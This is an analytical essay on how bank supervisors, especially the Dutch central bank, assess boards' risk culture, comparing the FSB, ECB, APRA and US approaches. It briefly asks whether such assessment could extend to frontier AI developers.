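# Supervisory assessment of risk culture in banks and its use at frontier AI developers

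## Bank supervision, risk culture and the question about AI developers

In a supervisory assessment of risk culture, a public authority studies how the people who run a bank recognise, take and handle risk together, and presses the bank to change habits that look dangerous. The Netherlands was the first country to do this systematically. Since about 2010, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has employed organisational psychologists who interview directors, survey staff and sit in on board meetings. Supervisors elsewhere have adopted parts of the method. A newer question is whether it would work at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

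### Supervisors and auditors

A bank supervisor is a public authority that examines individual banks and can require them to change. Banks are supervised because a failure can harm people other than the owners. Depositors can lose savings, and trouble at one large bank can spread to other banks and the wider economy. Much of a supervisor's traditional work is numerical. It checks whether a bank is solvent (owns more than it owes), liquid (can pay what falls due) and in control of its operations. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) leads this work through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), a joint system with national authorities such as DNB. Dickson (2015), then one of the ECB's senior supervisors, said in her speech *The relevance of the supervision of behaviour and culture to the SSM* that the ECB directly supervised 123 banks.

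An outside auditor also examines a bank, but for a narrower purpose. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says in its guidance *External audit* (2026) that the board and management are responsible for the financial statements and an independent auditor gives an opinion on them. An auditor can decline to approve the accounts but, unlike a supervisor, cannot order a bank to hold more capital or reorganise its risk department. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) notes that European law empowers the ECB to make a bank strengthen its "arrangements, processes, mechanisms and strategies".

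The two also differ in independence and publicity. A bank pays its auditor and can eventually choose another. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, the 2015 book in which the central bank explained its method to fellow supervisors, points out that a supervisor, unlike commercial parties, need not worry about keeping the client. However, an auditor's opinion appears with the published accounts, while DNB keeps its findings about each institution confidential and disguises the cases it publishes. This confidentiality may well help directors to talk freely, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the assessments are any good.

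A supervisor's power rests on law rather than on its own idea of a well-run bank. Dutch law requires banks to organise themselves so that their operations are controlled and sound. A European directive requires banks to have robust governance and supervisors to include a bank's corporate culture and values in their reviews. Supervisors also publish a good deal of non-binding guidance. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026), writing as vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, accepts that a bank's departure from a guide should therefore not by itself set off a reaction, and that supervisors have to tie their concern to the legal framework and to a risk at that particular bank.

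### Boards, control functions and risk appetite

Large Dutch financial institutions have a management board of executives, who run the firm, and a separate supervisory board of non-executives, who oversee them. The supervisory board is part of the bank and is distinct from the public supervisor. In many other countries, executives and non-executives sit on a single board. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) does not recommend one model over the other, but says some body should supervise management in either case.

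European guidelines ask the supervisory board to challenge what management proposes. Challenge here means that people able to change the outcome question a proposal or finding, which is more than asking a question and noting the answer. A board may have the right number of members, with the right expertise, enough time and timely papers, and still fail to challenge management. DNB interprets the requirement to mean that members must also hold to their own view when executives push back, and be tactful enough to preserve the working relationship.

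The control functions are the risk, compliance and internal audit staff who work below the boards and check the business. Together with the business units, they form what bankers and supervisors call the "three lines of defence". The first line is the business units that lend and trade, which own the risks they take. The second is the risk managers, who measure and report those risks independently of the units, and the compliance officers, who cover legal requirements. The third is the internal auditors, who examine whether the whole arrangement works and tell the board whether it does. They are bank employees, unlike the outside auditor who gives an opinion on the accounts.

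All of these people need a standard to check against, so the board sets a risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of risk it agrees in advance to bear in pursuit of its plans. Risk appetite has to stay within risk capacity, the most risk the bank could bear given its capital, controls and regulatory limits. A written statement records the appetite, and managers break it down into limits for each part of the business. For example, a board might cap loans to property developers at a certain share of the bank's capital. The lending department would then work within the cap, the risk staff would track the total, and any breach would go to the board.

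A bank can have all of these things on paper while its staff ignore them. Elderson (2023), in *Treading softly yet boldly*, warns that a supervisor who reads only the official handbooks would miss whether staff have to take the rules seriously or share an unspoken understanding that they are merely "nice to have". Such an understanding is part of a bank's culture.

### Culture, governance and conduct

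Most supervisors start, directly or indirectly, from a definition of organisational culture by Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations. Schein defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems of coping with the outside world and holding together. The assumptions worked well enough for members to regard them as valid, so members teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

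Schein distinguished three levels of culture. The surface level consists of artefacts, the things a visitor can see and hear, such as a logo or the way people dress. The next level consists of values, the principles and goals that people profess, such as transparency or putting the customer first. The deepest level consists of basic assumptions, the beliefs about people and the world that members take for granted, such as whether they can trust colleagues. DNB adapted the scheme into an iceberg, with behaviour above the waterline.

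By this definition, culture consists of assumptions that once worked, so a bank's success can entrench them, including those that have become dangerous. Many of these assumptions are also unconscious, so members cannot simply report them when asked. DNB calls these blind spots and adds that they involve neither denial nor unwillingness. They are a large part of the reason for sending in an outsider, and they suggest that a questionnaire alone is not enough.

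Risk culture is the part of a bank's culture that matters most to a supervisor. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines it as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviour related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. Under the FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014), a supervisor judges whether a bank's culture leads people to notice risks beyond the bank's appetite, report them upwards and deal with them in time. The guidance does not set a target culture for banks to copy.

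*Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), DNB's review of its work at 19 banks, describes one bank where risk management was high on the agenda. Yet top managers gave close attention only to commercial successes and took no particular notice when staff turned business away on sound risk grounds. Employees inferred that commercial success mattered more. Nobody had broken a rule or changed a policy, and an inspector who read only the bank's documents would probably have found nothing wrong.

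Governance means a bank's formal arrangements: its legal structure, the division of tasks between boards and shareholders, reporting lines, procedures and policies. Elderson calls this the bank's hardware and people's behaviour within it the software. The ECB treats governance as the more formal aspect of risk culture, while DNB, in *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, lists the two separately and observes that each shapes the other. Keeping the terms separate is more useful because the argument for inspecting behaviour depends on the possibility that a bank's governance is in order while its behaviour is not.

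Supervisors use "conduct" to mean how a bank treats its customers and the markets it trades in. Selling people unsuitable products and rigging a benchmark are both conduct failures. Some authorities specialise in conduct, whereas the ECB has no powers over consumer protection. But a conduct failure can also concern anyone responsible for a bank's soundness, because it can cost the bank a large sum of money. Employees at several banks manipulated Libor, an interest rate that served as the reference for mortgages and many other contracts, and Rabobank, a Dutch bank, paid €774 million in fines. Rabobank characterised the employees as rotten apples. DNB thought that faulty leadership, poor strategic choices or badly designed incentives might have fostered the manipulation. If so, a cultural weakness led to the conduct failure and the fines.

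### Why supervisors turned to behaviour after 2008

Governments responded to the 2008 financial crisis mainly with more rules. They raised capital requirements, made large banks plan for their own winding-up, restricted executive pay and required boards to have risk committees. In *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, an independent study based on interviews with 25 DNB staff, financial executives and advisers, Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) observe that even the regulators who spoke of culture mostly acted on individuals, for instance by screening directors for fitness or changing how banks paid them. DNB chose to study group behaviour instead.

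DNB did so because it concluded that the behaviour of boards and managers had been more at fault in the crisis than the governance structures they worked within. On this view, more committees and procedures would not have fixed the main weakness. The FSB came to a similar conclusion in 2014, when it called weak risk culture a root cause of the crisis, but the two findings are not independent. Dickson, who had chaired the FSB group behind the guidance, credits DNB with an important role in that group. Both findings are also retrospective judgements by experienced supervisors, which are weaker evidence than measurements.

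DNB's reasoning also includes a forecast that bad habits on a board will eventually show up in the accounts. Because this takes a long time, a supervisor who recognises the habits early gains time to act. Economists and supervisors describing the programme in 2015 on VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, wrote that undesirable behaviour today is the source of solvency and liquidity problems tomorrow. The method's value depends heavily on this empirical claim. Conley and colleagues found the reception in the Netherlands generally positive but judged the tangible effect still unproven.

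Sceptics raised other doubts from the start. Some of DNB's own staff wondered whether the central bank was exceeding its remit and doing the work of management consultants. Members of one conference audience told Dickson that supervisors should forget culture and fine the culprits heavily. She replied that a bank failure costs so much that a supervisor has to act before there is anything to prosecute. Elderson answers the complaint that culture is too vague to supervise by saying that behaviour is visible even if culture is not. That seems right, but the inspector still has to get from the behaviour to a sound judgement about risk, and Elderson concedes that this step is more subjective than checking a capital ratio.

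In 2009, DNB set out its plans in a policy vision on the "seven elements of an ethical culture", including openness to discussion and leading by example. Two members of its integrity unit, which had until then dealt with matters such as fraud and money laundering, spent seven months reading the research on leadership, decision-making and corporate culture. According to Conley and colleagues, DNB recruited four organisational psychologists, two specialists in change management and two lawyers with banking experience from 2010 onwards.

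DNB's own documents give different years for the start of the inspections. The 2015 book gives 2010, the 2023 review gives 2011, and the VoxEU column gives both. The programme most likely began in 2010, and its first themed round of inspections, on decision-making, in 2011. By 2015 DNB had carried out more than fifty inspections, twenty of them at banks and the rest at insurers, pension funds and trust offices.

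The FSB published its guidance in April 2014, with indicators for supervisors to look at, and the euro area's joint supervisory system began work on 4 November that year. DNB says that it began examining foreign banks in 2014 and that its method has been part of the European system since then. The claim about the method is only loosely true of the early years. In September 2015 Dickson said that the system's first review of governance, which covered all 123 banks, was not a Dutch-style assessment, and that the ECB had hired no psychologists, though it was consulting DNB about how best to use DNB's psychologists. Eight years later Elderson reported that the ECB was observing boardrooms and had begun to pilot deeper studies of risk culture at a small number of banks.

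In July 2024 the ECB consulted on a draft guide to its expectations on governance and risk culture and received over 1,000 comments. In June 2026 Elderson announced that a report on good practices, planned for early 2027, would replace the guide. The ECB says its commitment to sound risk culture has not changed.

### The question about frontier AI developers

A few companies decide when to train, test and release the most capable AI models, and a bad decision could do severe harm well beyond the company that made it. Outsiders see mainly documents. The central one is usually a safety framework, a developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its models. In Elderson's terms, this is hardware. A framework can specify which tests must come before a release and who must approve it, but a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone involved felt able to object, or what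 happened to the last person who did. Bank supervisors had much the same problem after 2008, and DNB responded by going into banks and observing how people behaved. Whether an assessor could learn in the same way how an AI developer makes decisions depends partly on how well the method has worked at banks, and partly on what would replace the legal powers that give bank supervisors access.

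## Deciding what to look for: the published standards for risk culture

Assessors of a bank's risk culture first have to decide which facts count as evidence of it. The FSB and DNB have both published standards for this. The FSB's guidance mainly lists what a bank with a sound risk culture tends to have and do, while DNB's iceberg model is closer to a theory of where risky behaviour comes from.

### The FSB's foundations and indicators

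The FSB begins with three foundations and has written separate papers on each. Risk governance covers the duties of the board, the chief risk officer and the control functions, along with an independent check on the whole arrangement. Risk appetite covers the limits within which the bank has agreed to work. Pay, the third foundation, should reflect the risks employees take on the bank's behalf, including those that have not yet led to a loss. In its November 2013 consultation draft, the FSB wrote that these foundations contribute to a sound risk culture but do not determine it.

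Beyond the foundations, the FSB lists four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The draft called the third just "effective challenge" and broke the four down into 33 points for supervisors to consider.

Tone from the top is the example that directors and senior managers set, which the FSB expects other staff to copy over time. The draft covers whether the board tracks how quickly managers fix problems that auditors and supervisors have raised, and whether it questions the unusually profitable parts of the business. High profits can mean that a unit is taking risks that nobody has measured, which is easy to overlook because high profits tend to attract praise. The FSB adds that a good tone at the top is far from sufficient and that the behaviour of middle managers matters too.

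Accountability means that employees answer for the risks they take, whatever the outcome. A trader who breaks a limit should face the same consequences whether the trade makes or loses money. The draft also places escalation, or reporting a problem to someone senior enough to act on it, under accountability. Supervisors should look for evidence that the bank checks whether its staff know how to escalate a problem and believe they can do so safely. Employees should also be able to say that a product makes them uneasy without having to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

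On communication and challenge, the FSB wants people to voice alternative views in practice, as well as being allowed to by policy. The chief risk officer should have the same standing as the heads of the business lines, and should have direct access to the board and use it effectively. A supervisor who checked only whether the officer had this access could miss that the officer had not spoken to the board alone for two years.

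Incentives include promotion as well as money. Annual reviews should consider audit findings and compliance with policy, and bonuses should depend partly on how well someone cooperates with the control functions. The draft suggests that a bank could treat its chief risk officer as a candidate for chief executive. If people from the risk department never get the top jobs, ambitious staff will probably conclude that working there won't help their careers.

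The FSB wants supervisors to weigh the indicators together, draw evidence from all their ordinary work at the bank, and look for the cause behind their findings. For example, if inspectors keep finding unreported breaches of lending limits, they would ask for each one to be corrected, but would also try to learn why staff don't report them and take the answer to the board.

The FSB said in the draft that it sets no target culture because differences in risk culture may stem partly from differences between companies and between countries. It also wanted supervisors to avoid undue influence over a bank's strategic decisions, which would be difficult if they prescribed a culture. Still, a list of 33 points is bound to favour some ways of running a bank over others. The FSB probably means that different cultures can meet the same tests.

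### DNB's iceberg

DNB's model has three layers, with behaviour at the top, group dynamics in the middle and mindset at the bottom. Schein's middle layer was professed values. DNB's focus on the relations between people makes sense for a supervisor that mainly examines boards.

DNB defines behaviour as everything people do that others can perceive, and tries to separate it from interpretation. For example, an observer can see that a man is running down the street but can only infer that he is heading for the subway. Inspectors concentrate on decision-making, leadership and communication, because groups whose members depend on each other need these to reach their goals. They study the group and how people in particular roles, such as the chief executive, interact with it. DNB assesses the competence of individual directors separately, in "fit and proper" tests.

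The middle layer, group dynamics, consists of the positions people take towards one another and the patterns that result. Inspectors assess whether members trust each other, compete or cooperate, and whether anyone can object to a colleague's conduct. DNB describes a board meeting at which the chief executive and the finance chief whispered while the chairman was speaking. The chief executive sat at arm's length from the table with folded arms, and another member stared at the ceiling. The inspectors suspected a lack of trust, and every member admitted this after the meeting.

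DNB cites Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment to show how strongly a group can affect its members. An experimenter told 40 men to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and about 65% of them continued to the highest level, 450 volts. The experiment is better evidence about obedience to authority than about peer pressure, so it is most relevant to boards with a powerful leader.

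Mindset, the deepest layer, consists of the beliefs and values that lead people to notice some things and ignore others. DNB contrasts trading floors, where a taste for excitement and quick results is common, with internal audit departments, most of which are cautious. Inspectors have to infer mindset from what people say and do.

Inspectors also have to decide whether what they see is a pattern or a coincidence. Impatience in one meeting means little, but a board that repeatedly makes strategic decisions on impulse could harm the bank.

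One of the model's five basic assumptions is that the bank is ultimately responsible for its own behaviour and culture. If a chief executive is too dominant, DNB will point out the risk and expect the board to deal with it, but it will not coach the chief executive. This keeps DNB from taking part in the bank's decisions.

DNB also assumes that supervisors can identify, assess and reduce these risks, which implies that culture can change. It bases this on organisational research and on a management tradition that it traces to *In Search of Excellence*. That 1982 book by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman treated culture as something managers could change, much like strategy or structure. DNB accepts that such change is complex and slow. It prefers to work on people's own motivation, because people who accept a goal are more likely to pursue it than those who merely obey.

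Another assumption is that inspectors should study culture together with the bank's strategy, business model and governance. In one of DNB's examples, an institution that had always sold through intermediaries decided that its service centre would deal with customers directly. Its employees were used to following detailed protocols and checklists, a habit that had been harmless under the old strategy but threatened the new one because they now had to solve problems in conversation.

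DNB's fourth assumption is that no single culture suits every bank. DNB says that institutions often ask it to describe the culture it wants, and that it refuses on principle because the people inside an institution know that institution best. It does, however, set minimum requirements. DNB considers groupthink, in which members of a group stop voicing doubts for the sake of agreement, a risk for any board in any situation.

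The remaining assumption is that supervisors should focus mainly on boards and top leaders, since they affect both a bank's performance and its ability to change. DNB supports this with studies that link the make-up of top management teams to company strategy and innovation. Many of these studies measure members' age, education or length of service. They offer some evidence that leaders matter, but they do not test whether the way a board argues affects the bank.

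### How the two schemes record a dominant chief executive

If a chief executive gives an opinion on each proposal before anyone else has spoken, and the other directors then agree, a supervisor using the FSB's draft would record this in at least two places. Under tone from the top, the supervisor would consider whether the bank has mechanisms, such as succession planning, that lessen the influence of dominant personalities. Under challenge, the supervisor would note that alternative views are not voiced in practice, and might check whether anyone regularly assesses how open senior managers are to dissent. The record would mostly list safeguards that are missing or not working.

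A DNB inspector would start with behaviour, looking at the order in which people speak and how often a proposal changes after discussion. In the group dynamics, the inspector might find that passive followers have made the chief executive's dominance possible. The mindset might be a shared belief that the chief executive has been right before and that objections waste time. DNB would then state the risk, which is that decisions are unbalanced because they are not challenged enough.

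The two records are compatible, but supervisors would probably raise different issues with the board depending on which one they used. With the FSB's record, they would tend to ask for better succession planning or a stronger risk officer. With DNB's, they would see the other directors as part of the problem, so replacing the chief executive might not fix it. DNB's record also requires more inference, particularly about mindset, which leaves more room for error.

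### European and Australian criteria

The ECB's definition of risk culture is close to the FSB's, but it includes "control" where the FSB's has "risk taking". ECIIA's *Risk Culture in Banking* (2025), a paper from the European confederation of internal auditors' institutes, quotes the ECB's definition as norms, attitudes and behaviours related to the awareness, management and control of risks. The difference may only be a drafting choice, although a reader could take the ECB's wording to favour restraint.

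The ECB's draft guide was meant to turn this definition into expectations for banks. Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), a law firm's summary, says that the draft followed "deep dives" into the risk culture of selected banks and was to replace a statement from 2016. The ECB had concluded that banks' progress was generally insufficient. It has since dropped the draft, so, unlike the FSB, it has no current guide on the subject. According to the ECB (2026), the report on good practices will appear only after the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, finishes revising its guidelines on internal governance.

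The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds in Australia, uses a longer list. APRA's *Risk Culture 10 Dimensions* defines each dimension in one sentence. For example, "Communication and Escalation" means that people discuss risk issues openly and speak up without fear of retribution. Most of the dimensions have an approximate counterpart in the FSB's scheme.

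| FSB foundation or indicator | Nearest APRA dimensions |
|---|---|
| Risk governance | Risk Governance and Controls |
| Risk appetite | Risk Appetite and Strategy |
| Tone from the top | Leadership; Alignment with Purpose and Values; Risk Culture Assessment and Board Oversight |
| Accountability | Responsibility and Accountability |
| Effective communication and challenge | Decision-Making and Challenge; Communication and Escalation |
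| Pay and incentives | Performance Management and Incentives |

APRA's remaining dimension, Risk Capabilities, covers skills, systems, data and staff well-being. The FSB's draft has only a brief point on training in this area. APRA also treats governance and risk appetite as part of risk culture, whereas the FSB treats them as foundations for it. Under APRA's scheme, a bank's poor limits and controls therefore count as weaknesses in its risk culture. This makes culture easier to document but blurs the distinction between a bank's formal arrangements and how its people behave.

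APRA seems to use a fixed list mainly to compare institutions. Bright Law's *APRA's Risk Culture 10 Dimensions Framework*, a law firm's account, describes a pilot staff survey in which each question belongs to one dimension, so that APRA can benchmark institutions against each other. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and on average 62% of staff responded. APRA does not expect institutions to adopt the framework themselves, and it too has not prescribed a culture. However, institutions that know APRA is comparing their scores have a reason to want high ones.

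### Objections to the indicators

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who agreed that culture mattered. In *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo (2013) accepted that failures of culture were central to the financial crisis. They put questions to chief executives and senior risk staff instead of making explicit recommendations. When the FSB published its draft later that year, they objected to several parts of it.

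They feared that banks would produce documents instead of improving their risk culture. The FSB wanted a bank's willingness to document its risk culture to count in the supervisor's assessment. A bank that knows this has good reason to produce value statements, escalation policies and training records, whether or not anyone behaves differently. The draft's wording gives some support to this worry, since five of its 33 points concern whether "mechanisms" exist for various purposes, and mechanisms are much easier to show to a supervisor than a habit of candour.

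The academics also thought that the FSB had confused prudence with soundness. A prudent bank avoids large risks, while a sound bank may take them if it understands them and can bear them. A bank that turns away good borrowers because its managers fear blame may look prudent but have an unhealthy culture. Supervisors who reward caution for its own sake could push banks towards such a culture.

Their remaining complaint was that "tone" is a noisy indicator, meaning that it varies for reasons unrelated to risk culture. Some directors speak well about risk because they are good speakers or because the supervisor is in the room, while others say little but ask the right question when a loan looks doubtful. Staff several levels below them may not hear any of this.

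The FSB (2014) said that it had revised the guidance in light of the comments. The draft favoured "prudent risk-taking", while the FSB's summary of the final text refers to "sound risk-taking". This change is consistent with the academics having won their point about prudence. They had less success with documentation, which still counts in the assessment. The FSB's best reply to that criticism is its instruction to gather evidence from the full range of supervisory work, so that banks do not treat the assessment as a compliance exercise. This helps only if supervisors spend enough time on things other than documents. The FSB kept tone, but as one of several indicators that supervisors should read together.

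The complaint about documents applies less to DNB, because its model starts with behaviour. DNB is more exposed to an objection from the London consultancy Paradigm Risk Consulting, whose *Submission to FSB in response to their Guidance on Supervisory Interaction* accused recent papers of "fetishizing risk culture" and warned that uncritical assessors will find the confirmation they seek. An inspector who expects a weak board can interpret silence as fear and argument as hostility. The idea of a blind spot makes this worse, since an inspector can take a board's denial of a problem as a sign of how deep the problem goes.

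DNB cites the consultancy with approval on a different point, that a blueprint would create the illusion that culture can be fixed by pressing the right buttons. DNB has to rely on its method to reduce the risk that assessors find only what they expect. It separates observation from interpretation, looks for repeated patterns, and accepts a finding only when several methods support it. In the case of the whispering executives, the members' admission of distrust did corroborate the interpretation, although a leading question could have prompted it. These precautions help but are incomplete, because the same team may bring the same expectation to every method.

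DNB reported in 2015 that more than half of the boards it had assessed had serious problems with their culture. Inspectors may have seen problems because they were looking for them, or DNB may equally have chosen boards that did have problems, since concern about an institution was one of its reasons for assessing it. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how often inspectors cleared a board that they had expected to fail, and how the boards they criticised later fared.

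### Where supervisors stand in 2025 and 2026

Surprisingly, DNB's own chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, also has doubts. He was interviewed for Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection from a company that sells culture-risk services. Maijoor sees a strong link between governance and culture but is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part". He is reluctant, for a legal reason, to assess the culture of top management teams by focusing on personal styles and board interactions. A supervisor has to connect its work clearly to its prudential powers and objectives, and he thinks such assessments make this difficult.

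This differs considerably from the 2015 DNB book, which focused on interactions on the board. Maijoor would also record a dominant chief executive differently. His example is a chief executive with a dominant shareholding, which may make staff hesitate to speak up about bad news. He also mentions boards that formally act as one body although the small print gives some members more rights than others. In both cases the supervisor can start with a fact about governance and infer behaviour from it. This makes the finding easier to defend, but it would miss a chief executive who dominates through personality under ordinary rules. Maijoor leaves room for a private conversation in such cases. He also takes fit and proper tests seriously because he thinks changes in a few key positions can transform an institution.

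The ECB has softened the form of its guidance but still defends the reasoning behind it. The ECB's Elderson calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble at a bank, because it lets risks build up before they affect capital.

Australia is moving towards firmer duties for boards. APRA said in a 2026 consultation paper that, in its experience, risks are more likely to become problems where governance is weak. Clayton Utz's *APRA's governance reset* explains that boards could not delegate oversight of culture, including risk culture, under APRA's draft governance standard. The same package would let them delegate lower-value compliance work to free their time. APRA planned to issue the final standard in late 2026 and expects it to take effect from early 2028.

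American regulators have moved in the opposite direction. On 27 August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, issued a joint rule on when examiners may formally criticise a bank. The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", a legal ground for enforcement. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), such a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already caused material harm or, if it continues, be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial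 risks". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

A similar change is under way in CAMELS, the system by which US supervisors rate banks on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), a council of the federal regulators, completed the system's first comprehensive revision in 30 years, which concentrates on risks that would materially affect a bank's finances. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported that the industry had urged regulators to consider dropping the management rating altogether, but the revision keeps the system's basic structure. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports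 that OCC examiners will keep using the old version until the agency adopts the new one through its own procedures.

Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argued against the proposal while it was out for comment, saying that less scrutiny of management quality would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. The American agencies share the academics' distrust of paperwork, but they respond by directing examiners towards finances, whereas the academics wanted the study of culture to focus more on substance.

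The new American definition allows findings about behaviour, since it covers practices that are likely to cause material harm even if they have not yet done so. An examiner could in principle criticise a board that never challenges its chief executive, but would have to show that the habit was likely to cost the bank a material sum. That would be much easier if the examiner knew how often such warnings had proved right.

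## Choosing the institution, the decision to study and the inspection team

How often a supervisor's warnings prove right depends partly on which institutions it inspects. DNB mostly inspects the ones that already worry it.

### How DNB selects institutions

DNB treats behaviour, culture and governance as one of four "risk drivers", or underlying conditions that can lead to problems. The other three are an institution's business model, its IT and its risk management. Supervisors analyse these drivers across the sector to find the greatest risks. They look for signs of behavioural risk such as major changes in senior management, unsound conduct by a key figure, or failure to comply with rules.

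Signals also come from the supervisors who deal with an institution all year. In one anonymised case, a midsize firm with a history of compliance and integrity problems had run into financial difficulty and was taking up a disproportionate amount of its supervisors' time. They had tried structural measures, including a clearer place for risk management in the organisation, and formal ones, including a fine, but neither had much effect. They asked for the behaviour specialists because they could not grasp something about how people at the firm behaved. The case is a good argument for sending in psychologists, since the usual remedies had failed, but the firm's troubles were obvious well before the psychologists arrived.

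Sometimes inspectors see the same problem at several institutions, and DNB then studies it as a theme. While examining decision-making and board effectiveness, inspectors noticed that many institutions were attempting large changes under pressure from customers, politicians and shareholders. In 2014 DNB therefore studied the capacity for change at several banks and insurers, together with the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), the country's other financial supervisor.

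DNB's *Op weg van reflex naar reflectie* (2023), the Dutch text of its review of 19 banks, says that risks or worries about behaviour and culture led directly to most of the inspections. Nine of the banks were foreign. Most of the 19 had a large influence on financial stability or posed large risks to it, and DNB was closely involved with some of them for several years in a row.

This is a sensible way to use a small team, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. The review found that half of the 19 banks had too flattering a view of their own risk culture, but this does not mean that half of all banks do. Trends are also hard to interpret. When DNB (2023) announced the review, its researchers described it as part of a long-term study that allows comparisons with earlier years. But if DNB visited less troubled banks in the later years, the average would improve even if no bank had changed.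 A bank that DNB inspects at its worst moment may also well improve without the inspection. The review notes that DNB tailors each inspection to the institution, so even comparisons between banks are only partly possible.

I would expect the larger cost to fall on early warning, except that no one has measured it.

If supervisors select banks based on existing concerns, they will tend to miss those that look healthy but whose boards have dangerous habits, where an early warning would be most useful. Themed rounds could help if they include institutions that nobody is worried about. Inspecting a few boards at random each year would help more, because it would also show how often inspectors find serious faults in ordinary boards.

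### The four types of inspection

By 2015 DNB had four standard types of inspection.

| Type | What inspectors study | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Board effectiveness | How a board decides, leads, communicates and works as a group | The board's behaviour may be harming its performance |
| Change effectiveness | Whether people understand a planned change, want it, can carry it out and can learn from it | The institution is attempting a large reorganisation or a change of culture |
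| Risk culture | Habits that affect how people notice, take and manage risk | Those habits may be distorting decisions about risk |
| Root-cause analysis | The behaviour, group dynamics and mindset behind a known problem | The problem is difficult and persistent |

Most of the early inspections concerned board effectiveness. For change effectiveness, DNB agrees the central question with the institution because it wants the institution's support. Root-cause analysis is the only type that DNB describes as off-site research. But Mirea Raaijmakers, the organisational psychologist who edited DNB's 2015 book, told Starling Insights that it is almost impossible to assess the informal side of an organisation off-site from policies and controls alone. Off-site analysis therefore probably works best where supervisors already know the people well.

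Inspectors also have to choose which group to study. They usually choose the boards, though DNB has sometimes studied commercial teams, middle managers or control functions. Some bankers told Conley and colleagues that this focus on the top was misleading, and one called middle management the most important agent of change in a bank. The objection has some merit for a large bank, where a well-behaved board may know little about a trading desk. But a board is small enough for a few inspectors to study thoroughly.

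### The legal mandate and its limit

Institutions cannot opt out of DNB's supervision, but DNB needs a legal basis for what it asks of them. It relies on article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires institutions to keep their operations controlled and sound and puts the European requirement for robust governance into Dutch law. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, robust governance requires, among other things, that executives and the people who oversee them interact effectively. DNB concludes that it needs psychological methods, as well as legal and financial ones, to find out whether they do.

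The argument is reasonable, but "interact effectively" is a much vaguer standard than a capital ratio. No article forbids a dominant chief executive. An industry consultant made this point to Conley and colleagues by inventing an "Article 174 Part B" that DNB would need but does not have. DNB therefore has to explain why the dominance is dangerous. For example, it might argue that directors have stopped objecting to the chief executive's proposals, that the board therefore approved an acquisition without testing the price, and that another such purchase could cost the bank much of its capital. DNB needs evidence for each step, and the bank can dispute any of them.

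*To catch a frisbee* (2018), a study in a Dutch journal of financial law, notes that this kind of supervision has no formal sanctions of its own and that it is not immediately clear which rules it enforces. DNB can still act when behaviour leads an institution to break some other rule. A more basic objection, which an in-house lawyer raised with Conley and colleagues, is that a supervisor makes law without democratic control when it turns broad principles into its own detailed rules. DNB largely meets this objection by refusing to prescribe a culture, although its minimum requirements do look somewhat like rules.

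Raaijmakers considers a sound legal framework essential, partly because most of the accountants, lawyers and economists she worked with expect one. She also says the institutions that really push back are always those with the most problems. That may be her experience, but it would be risky for inspectors to treat it as a rule, since a bank with a healthy culture can also have a good legal objection.

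### The team and its capacity

DNB's board had to approve the programme before its launch. The first eight recruits had expertise in psychology, change management and law between them. This mix suits the work because inspectors have to interpret group behaviour, connect it to the law and judge whether a bank's remedy is likely to succeed. By 2015 the team also included a former regional managing director of a commercial bank and former human resources managers.

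DNB put the team in a separate expert centre so that it could act as a counterweight to the ordinary supervisors. At least two team members take part in every inspection, to reduce bias. The separation is useful because ordinary supervisors may have spent years arguing with a bank and formed a fixed opinion of it. But it is only partial, because the specialists get much of their background information from those same supervisors.

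Bankers complained to Conley and colleagues that the inspectors were too junior. One person said older directors were annoyed at having a 32-year-old in the room judging their work. The nine team members introduced in DNB's 2015 book were roughly 30 to 57 years old at the time, so the complaint fits some better than others. A young inspector can still be a good observer, but a director who doesn't respect an inspector may say less in an interview.

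Capacity is a harder problem. Wijnand Nuijts, then head of the team, told FINSIA, an Australasian professional body for finance, that the team had 13 experts and had carried out about 100 assessments in eight years. That is roughly a dozen a year, across banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. The desk research, surveys and interviews for each took around two months. At that rate, a similar team would need about ten years to assess all 123 banks that the ECB directly supervised in 2015.

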